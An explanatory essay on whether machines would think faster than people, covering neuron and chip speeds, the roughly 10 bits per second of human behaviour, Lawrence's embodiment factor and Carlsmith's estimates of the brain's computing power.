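# Machine Speed, Human Information Processing and the Limits of Self-Learning

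## What does it mean to say that machines think faster than people?

The basic parts of a computer run far faster than those of a brain. A brain cell sends at most a few hundred electrical pulses per second, while a computer chip goes through billions of steps. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that a machine able to think as people do would think enormously faster than they do. This conclusion matters in debates about catastrophic risk because people would find it hard to supervise a mind that does years of thinking in an afternoon.

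The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The research group AI Impacts has put the passage online as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom writes that neurons peak at about 200 Hz, or 200 signals per second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles per second, which is ten million times the neuron's peak rate. He adds that nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, whereas electronic processing cores can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second.

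A brain's slow parts limit what it can do. Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen, so it has to run a vast number of steps in parallel. Slow signals also limit its size. If any two parts of a system must be able to send a signal and get one back within 10 milliseconds, a signal moving at 120 metres per second can cover only 1.2 metres in that time, so the parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart. An electronic system under the same time limit could be as big as a dwarf planet.

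The 200 Hz figure is a round number, and some neurons fire faster. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* reports that one fast type of neuron in slices of human cortex sustained up to 338 pulses per second and briefly reached 453. Most neurons are far slower. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* puts the average at somewhere between 0.1 and 2 pulses per second, and estimates from the time a neuron needs to recover that few could exceed 1,000. A 2 GHz chip is two million times faster than a neuron firing at that limit, and billions of times faster than an average one. The chip is far faster on any of these figures, so the argument does not depend on the exact number.

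Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, make the argument more carefully in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website. They start from transistors that switch billions of times per second and neurons that fire a hundred times per second, a ratio of ten million. Even if it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural pulse, they argue, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

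The figure of a thousand counts operations performed one after another. Any number of transistors can work in parallel, because only the length of the chain affects the speed. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave out the work that determines whether a neuron fires. Scientists have no agreed figure for that work, and Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than a thousand switches. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on a judgement rather than a measurement. But the argument can tolerate a fairly large error, since the machine would still be a thousand times faster if the chain were ten times longer than they allow.

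If they are right, physics permits some machine, with as much hardware as it needs, to run human-style thought very fast. They have not shown that any actual machine does so. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) objects that a chip's clock rate does not measure thinking speed. In both brains and computers, a lot of machinery lies between the switching of a single component and a thought.

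### Spikes and tokens

The human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. Joe Carlsmith describes how they work in a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, written for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). A neuron receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a single long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its outer membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells, where the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and slightly raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with the history of activity on both sides. The brain therefore changes its own connections as it works.

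A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To produce a token, the model runs a forward pass, in which the input goes through all the layers of a neural network, a large mathematical structure loosely inspired by neurons. The result is a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Models that reason at length before they answer do so by writing more tokens, so they also produce their reasoning one token at a time.

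Graphics processors can do much of the arithmetic inside one forward pass simultaneously, but a standard language model generates tokens one at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the model cannot compute the next token until the software has chosen the previous one, and *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) adds that no two of these steps can run in parallel within a single request. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses, although each accepted token still depends on the one before. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) covers designs that depart further from the usual practice of one token per pass and generate several tokens per step.

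Each token requires a full pass through the network, and each pass takes a great many chip cycles. A chip that runs at two billion cycles per second therefore produces far fewer than two billion tokens per second.

### Switching rate, serial speed and throughput

"Faster" can refer to at least three quantities, which the popular version of the argument conflates. A bakery illustrates all three. The mixer's whisk turns ten times per second, which corresponds to the switching rate of a component. A cake takes two hours from flour to icing because the batter must be mixed before it is baked, and the cake must be baked before it is iced. This corresponds to serial speed, or how quickly steps can follow one another when each needs the result of the last. The bakery makes 400 cakes a day, which is its throughput, or the total amount of work or information handled in a given time, counting everything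 done in parallel.

A bakery that fits a whisk that turns ten times faster finishes each cake a few minutes sooner. If it installs ten more ovens instead, it may greatly increase its daily output while every customer still waits as long as before.

Individual neurons are slow, but the brain has a vast number of them working in parallel. If some 86 billion neurons each fire between 0.1 and 2 times per second, the brain produces between 9 and 170 billion spikes every second. A data centre that serves a million people at once also has enormous throughput, though each user still receives tokens one after another. Bostrom's figures of 200 Hz and 2 GHz are switching rates, and his point about the hundred steps per second concerns serial speed. Neither compares throughput, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the brain still compared well with digital computers on that measure.

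More hardware can increase both serial speed and throughput, though not equally. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between speeding up sequential computation and adding parallel computation, which they call depth and breadth. Increasing breadth largely means buying more machines, while increasing depth requires faster chips, fewer sequential steps or some way to avoid working in sequence.

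Throughput also needs a unit, and two are in common use. The unit for information is the bit, which is the information gained by settling one choice between two equally likely options. Settling a choice among N equally likely options yields log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight yields three. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. A well-designed question halves the remaining candidates and so yields one bit. Twenty such questions can single out one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser routinely wins, the first player must have been able to choose among about a million things in a few seconds, which fits the paper's estimate that people think at about 10 bits per second.

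The usual unit of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are basic arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith warns that a FLOP/s figure leaves out memory and the speed at which data move around, and that without enough of either, the arithmetic units sit idle. The figure is also the same whether a trillion operations per second form one long chain or a million short ones.

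Bits per second and FLOP/s are not interchangeable. When a chess program picks one of 32 equally likely moves, its choice conveys five bits, whether it performed a thousand operations or a trillion to make it. Comparing a person's bits per second with a machine's FLOP/s therefore compares the person's rate of output with the machine's rate of internal operations.

### What a faster mind would be

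The speed argument concerns systems with general ability, not narrow tools such as pocket calculators, which already do arithmetic faster than any person. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify, since it can do nothing else.

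Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far a system must surpass humans. Bostrom requires only that it greatly outperform them in virtually every field. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Their definition therefore includes some speed.

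Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, compares the three forms to a baker's options of baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

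Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. The emulation is a computer copy of a brain, detailed enough to think as the original does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup take several hours to reach the carpet, though a fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so a little over an hour would be more accurate. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The example is convenient because it assumes a human mind and varies only the speed. For an AI of any other design, someone must first show that it can do what a human mind does.

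Small tasks show the difference between working faster and adding people. The reading guide suggests that someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A group needs work that it can divide, and dividing it requires more communication.

Speed and quality do not always go together either. *Building Safer AGI* points out that an AI on restricted hardware might think no faster than a person and still be superintelligent in quality. Bostrom holds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so that a fast mind might use its extra time to design a better one. But that is a separate claim, and a comparison of neurons with processors by itself supports speed superintelligence at most.

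### Learning without human examples

Even a fast machine has to acquire its skill, and language models get much of theirs from text that people wrote. Self-learning instead means learning from tasks, data or feedback that the system produces or gathers itself. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games that it played against itself during training, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. People did not have to supply example games or grade the moves, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

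Speed helps with this kind of learning. A person who played ten games of Go every day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. A machine can practice more than any person could in a lifetime, at least where practice is easy to run and the result is easy to check.

Self-learning differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Some expect this process to end in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid climb to superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go by playing against itself, but its programmers had written its learning method, and the games did not change that method. A coding system that finds a cheaper way to train its successor contributes to recursive self-improvement even if everything it knows came from human examples.

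Genewein and colleagues define recursive improvement more broadly, counting both the automation of AI research and training on self-generated data, as in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. This is partly justified, since a stronger player produces stronger games for the next round of training. But the narrower usage is still worth keeping, because a system's success at learning by practice under a fixed method is weak evidence about whether better AI would keep finding better methods.

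The speed argument therefore does not settle whether machines would process information faster than people and, if so, whether they would do so in serial speed, throughput or both. It also leaves open whether self-learning could provide what speed alone does not.

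## How much information does a person process each second?

Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948, and within a few years psychologists were using it to measure how fast people process information. They treated a person as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with a stimulus at one end and an action at the other. They calculated the rate by dividing the number of bits the action conveys by the time the person needs.

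In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick had people press the matching key as lamps flashed in random order. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) reports that their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling of the choices, or one extra bit, added the same amount of time. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, using the bit as his unit. The rate was about 5 bits per second, or about a fifth of a second per bit.

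In 1954, Paul Fitts studied movement, which Hick had assumed always took the same time in his own study of decisions. Fitts's subjects moved a forearm back and forth between two targets as fast as they could. Distant or narrow targets are harder to hit, and Fitts measured this difficulty in bits, adding one bit when the distance doubles or the width halves. He divided the bits by the time per movement to get a rate. Practiced subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four of his tasks, and the rate was nearly the same for easy and hard targets.

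### Typists, card decks and pictures

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, collected these and later measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They compiled existing studies, articles and Guinness records and calculated many of the rates themselves, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words per minute. That is two words per second, or ten keystrokes at five characters per word. If the typist chose among 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would convey five bits and the total would be 50 bits per second. But letters in English are far from equally likely, and a reader can often guess the next one. For options with unequal probabilities, the average information is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability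 of option i. It shrinks as the outcome becomes easier to predict. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at only about one bit per character, which gives:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, so they evidently rely on this predictability. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister puts the result another way, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in any given second. Picking one of them yields ten bits.

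Memory contests offer a test that does not depend on typing speed. A deck of 52 cards can be arranged in 52! orders, or about 2²²⁶, so the order of a shuffled deck holds about 226 bits. The 2018 world record holder studied a deck for 12.74 seconds and later recalled the whole order. The rate during study was 226 ÷ 12.74, or about 17.7 bits per second.

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving separates perception from movement even more clearly. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in a little over seven seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Studying the cube took nearly as long as turning it, whereas it should have taken far less time if slow fingers were the bottleneck.

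The table gives most of the rates that Zheng and Meister report, from lowest to highest.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
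| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects in a picture | 30–50 |

Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range as about 5 to 20 bits per second. The last three rows are above that range, partly because of how the bits were counted. The figure for speech is the information in each syllable multiplied by the number of syllables per second. Speakers of faster languages convey less information in each syllable, so the product stays near 39 bits per second. The researchers who calculated it acknowledge that they did not remove all the redundancy in language, so the true rate is lower. Narration at 160 words per minute, counted at one bit per character like typing, comes to only 13 bits per second.

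The figure for object recognition comes from a 1956 experiment. Fifty people saw a picture of 16 objects for half a second, and most could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about ten bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But this calculation counts only the viewing time, and people may well have kept working out what they had seen after the picture disappeared.

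Some of the paper's arithmetic is also imprecise. Its table lists professional players of the video game StarCraft at 10 bits per second, while its appendix calculates 16.7. The paper's figure of 7 for Tetris looks like a mistake, because a piece with 36 possible placements carries up to 5.2 bits, and three or four pieces per second would give 16 to 21 bits per second. These corrections matter little because the estimate is meant only to give the right order of magnitude, but "between 5 and 50 bits per second" would still be a fairer summary than "10".

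The rate also varies more than Hick and Fitts believed. Lam and Zénon had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick and separated the movements they could predict from the corrections they had to make on the spot. The corrections ran at 1 to 12 bits per second, rising as the target became harder to predict. People seem to put in more effort when it improves their performance, so 10 bits per second is better seen as a rough ceiling than as a steady pace. Some mental work has a lower ceiling. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at about 3 to 4 bits per second.

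### A billion bits in, ten bits out

The senses take in far more than this. Each eye has about six million cones, the cells that do most of the work of seeing in daylight. A cone turns light into a voltage whose range is about a hundred times larger than its random noise and which can change some 20 times per second. From these figures Zheng and Meister calculate that a cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, which makes 1.6 billion for all the cones of one eye. They round the sensory input to 10⁹ bits per second and divide it by the rate of behaviour:

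10⁹ bits/s ÷ 10 bits/s = 10⁸

They call this ratio the sifting number. For every bit that the typist uses, about 100 million bits reach the senses.

The ratio depends heavily on where one measures the input. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and Zheng and Meister estimate that they carry at most 100 million bits per second, since the retina has already compressed the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of ten million, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. That figure lowers the ratio to 10⁶. The cone figure is also a maximum, reached only in strong, quickly changing light, and neighbouring cones usually receive much the same light. A sifting number of 10⁸ is therefore at the high end, though a ratio of 10⁶ would be nearly as puzzling.

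Zheng and Meister describe the brain as working in two modes. The "outer brain" deals with the senses and muscles and handles huge amounts of data in parallel. In the visual cortex, for example, thousands of small modules each analyse their own patch of the scene. The "inner brain" combines the few bits that matter for behaviour at a given moment with goals and memories, and decides what to do. It appears to do one thing at a time. People who face two tasks at once delay the second until they have dealt with the first, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another.

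Nobody knows why the inner brain is so slow. Meister points out in The Transmitter that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, has about a billion neurons, while computer models can make simple decisions with a few thousand. He suspects the difficult part is switching. A driver looks from the windscreen to the mirror to the speedometer, and each glance requires a different ten bits of the incoming sensory information. Routing the right bits may take many neurons. Experiments have yet to test this guess, and most laboratory tasks could not, because they have an animal or a person make the same simple choice repeatedly.

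### What counts as information

Any such estimate depends on which differences in behaviour count. Someone who scratches a toe makes a movement that one could record to the nearest centimetre or the nearest micrometre, and the finer the measurement, the more bits it yields. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by assigning a task. For a typist, hitting a different key matters, while hitting the same key a millisecond later does not. The information rate is then

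I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the person's actions and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context C, including the task. What remains is noise. If the typist makes no mistakes, the manuscript predicts every keystroke, and the noise is zero.

Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics gets a different number by counting body positions in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a post on the company's website. If 14 groups of joints can each take any of ten positions, ten times per second, the body could express about 465 bits per second. This is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement, because it treats every combination of positions as a separate choice, although joints move together and people do not choose each angle.

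Repetition offers a less arbitrary test, since a person who can reproduce a movement precisely must have some control over its details. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) quotes a passage in which Fitts wrote that only the variability between repeated efforts limits the information in a continuous movement. *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements* (Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea by having a person perform the same sequence twice and calculating how much information the two performances share. This measure can cover dancing, which Zheng and Meister leave out because its information rate would be hard to define. If a dancer repeats the exact curve of an arm movement, the measure counts the information in the curve as well as in the choice to raise the arm.

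Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised the most important objection. He told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski set out the objection in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information that a person processes.

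Zheng and Meister had already replied to the objection that many people feel they see a whole scene in rich detail, which would require far more than 10 bits per second. They call this feeling an illusion. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the centre of gaze, and the rest seems sharp because people find detail wherever they look. Dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the table soon notice how little they took in.

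They also consider whether images that people never consciously notice might still shape the brain. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. A brain that learns to expect a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180 has gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The same statistics apply everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't need to learn them separately for each point.

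The reply about visual detail is convincing for conscious perception. The kitten calculation is weaker because it shows only that one well-studied kind of unconscious learning may need little information. Neither reply answers Sauerbrei's objection, which concerns the moment-to-moment control of the body rather than what the brain stores. Someone who catches their balance on ice responds within a fraction of a second to signals from the inner ear, eyes, skin and dozens of muscles, and counting that as a single choice to stay upright leaves out most of what the nervous system did.

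The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Sauerbrei called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and Zheng and Meister assign muscle control to the fast outer brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reconciles them by distinguishing between choosing an action and carrying it out. A skilled cube solver may make only a few choices per second about which face to turn, and the 10-bit figure measures those choices. It excludes the grip, muscle coordination, touch and vision involved in each turn because they serve a choice the solver has already made.

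The relevant figure depends on the comparison. The low figure applies to a person supervising an AI system, who reads, judges and decides. It would be badly misleading for a robot that has to cross a rocky slope as well as a hiker does.

### Slow output and heavy computation

A system with a low output rate can still do a lot of computing internally. A chess program, for example, may use a trillion operations to choose a move that carries five bits. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so its answer carries about ten bits. To produce that answer, it processes an image of about 1.2 million bits with 650,000 artificial neurons.

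The same holds for nervous systems. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. In data they analysed from flies tethered in front of a rotating scene, the flies' steering conveyed about 0.6 bits per second, roughly a hundredth of what one neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. Estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s are meant to measure this internal work, and a person's typing speed doesn't limit them.

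Zheng and Meister think people are mistaken when they feel that their thoughts run far ahead of what they can say or type. They compare this to the mistaken impression of seeing everything sharply. A person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and this feels like thinking all of them at once. Elon Musk has given the supposed gap between thought and speech or typing as a reason for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He says people have a "bandwidth problem" and that a faster connection would let them live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

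The prediction is plausible but goes further than the evidence. All of the measurements are of people acting through an ordinary body, and Jiang notes that they don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, whose rate is still unknown. The card and cube contests are evidence against a much faster stream because they time how quickly people take information in, but the contestants still had to show what they had learned by acting on it.

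A brain-computer interface would have to outperform speech to show whether the brain has more information to send, but today's interfaces are slower than the hands and voice. One implant turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a brain-computer interface to hit targets on a screen managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second by Fitts's measure, compared with roughly 5 to 6 with a mouse.

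### Lawrence's embodiment factor

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares internal work with communication in a single ratio, which he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = internal processing capacity ÷ rate of input and output

People have a much higher embodiment factor than computers because they process a great deal of information but communicate it slowly, whereas computers can exchange data almost as fast as they can process it. Estimates of the brain's processing capacity vary widely, so the human value is uncertain, but the difference between people and computers is larger than that uncertainty.

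Lawrence argues that the narrow channel has shaped how people think. As Genewein and colleagues present his view, people cannot transmit everything they know, so they have to form deep internal models of the world and of each other, with layers of abstraction that let them predict, plan and communicate in few words. Suppose a builder tells a colleague, "The cellar again." The colleague has to know which house they are working on, remember that its cellar floods, and guess that the builder wants the pump. Three words are enough because each has a model of the job and of what the other knows. Two computers could exchange the complete records of the site. Lawrence suspects that machines with such wide channels may never need abstractions like these, and so may develop very different ones or none at all.

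The ratio alone is not enough to support this argument, attractive as it is. A tethered fly also seems to do far more processing than its steering reveals, and nobody credits flies with deep models of other minds. Xie and Alanwar also point out that human brains share no memory, so people would need a common code of words and concepts even if they could talk a thousand times faster. In their view, the slow rate explains how tightly language compresses its content, but a shared code exists because minds are separate. Some of what Lawrence attributes to the narrow channel may therefore come from that separateness.

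Language models are a partial counterexample. They take in text faster than anyone can read, but Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human data seems to produce systems that can understand human abstractions and reason with them, at least to some degree. Lawrence could answer that the models inherited those abstractions from people, who had needed them. If so, the harder test would be whether a machine forms such abstractions when it learns without human examples and has no narrow channel to force it to summarise.

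## How much computing does the brain do, and have machines matched it?

Calculating Lawrence's embodiment factor requires knowing how much processing the brain does, which no instrument measures. The most detailed estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. He is a philosopher by training and describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

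He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is taking at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as the average reviewer. He considers only inputs and outputs, so the computer may work nothing like a brain, and the estimate has no bearing on whether it would be conscious.

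Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to match the brain, but less might do. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Using as many bricks as the old bridge would work, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to, and Carlsmith has similar doubts about a FLOP/s "equivalent" of the brain. His figure also assumes that the computer has the right software and enough fast memory.

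### Counting spikes

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which he also describes in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He estimates how much computing it would take to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do, by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's strength to a running total in the next neuron, which takes one operation. He allows up to 100 operations per spike in case the real effect is more complicated.

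Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes/s × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike/s × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The upper figure would be enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents that produce a spike. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this level of detail unnecessary.

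Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in 1998. As Carlsmith quotes it, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and five bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The result is high because of the firing rate he assumed. With 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which is much closer to the measured average, the same calculation gives between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

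Many other writers have multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates, with results from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith points out that these estimates differ mostly in their input numbers and share nearly the same assumptions. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence, because if counting spikes misses something important, all of them are wrong.

### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach, the functional method, starts from a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations per second and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

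Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but Carlsmith objects that it does much more. It can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying by those factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from Moravec's starting point and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from the neural networks, and a range of eight orders of magnitude is too wide to settle much.

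Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then guesses that full human performance would take 100 times as much, and that this kind of recognition uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain's capacity. The result is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other plausible guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, and he calls the inputs "very made-up".

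### Heat and wiring

Physics may limit how much computing the brain can do. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

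A computer running on the same power could therefore do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit. The limit drops to about 10²¹ FLOP/s for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ with the kind of multiplier circuits engineers build today. These figures don't strictly limit the brain, because it may not use operations like these, and in theory a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Several of Carlsmith's experts were still confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOPs needed to match it. He finds this persuasive, mostly because biological hardware is likely to waste a lot of energy.

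The last approach, the communication method, estimates how much the brain computes from its capacity to move information, and it has produced conflicting results. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts compared the brain with eight supercomputers, using a measure of how fast a machine can follow links in a network, and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

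In his judgment, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### What the count could miss

Counting one operation per spike assumes that a neuron only adds up its inputs. Real dendrites may do more, because signals that arrive on the same branch can affect each other. To account for this, the inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike in 2005 and got 10¹⁹ per second for the whole brain. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, and they needed a network with several layers to do it. Carlsmith notes that their network could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, or 10¹⁰ per neuron, which is 10,000 times the most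 he allows.

The study is good evidence that a neuron does more than add up its inputs. It is much weaker evidence of how much computation a neuron requires, since a network trained to imitate another program can use far more computation than the program itself. No one has shown that a brain's abilities depend on the exact timing of every spike. If they do, the computation required also rises because a simulation may have to update every synapse at every moment, whether or not a spike has arrived. At a thousand updates per synapse per second and one operation per update, this alone would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

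The brain also uses signals other than spikes. Neurons release more than a hundred kinds of small proteins, along with gases such as nitric oxide, which can drift through the surrounding tissue and affect many cells. Glial cells, long regarded as mere support for neurons, may play a part too. Carlsmith accepts that these signals may matter but doubts that they would add much to the computing required, because each kind is slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes, or less clearly relevant. For example, a chemical that changes the activity of a whole region over several seconds needs few updates. He makes a similar argument about learning, since many of the changes that store experience happen slowly compared with spikes, though he calls the amount of computing needed for learning a significant source of uncertainty.

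The figure could equally be too high. Neurons are noisy, and many of them do much the same thing as their neighbours, so a model might follow whole groups instead of individual cells. Engineers also have more freedom than evolution, which had to build the brain out of cells, fit it into a skull and run it on very little energy, without ever being able to start again from a clean design. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, though he admits that it's generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required.

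How much detail a model needs also depends on its purpose. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom of what it would take to emulate a brain. Their estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on the subject seemed to favour a level of detail that would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. These figures don't contradict Carlsmith's, because copying a particular brain is a stricter goal than matching what brains can do.

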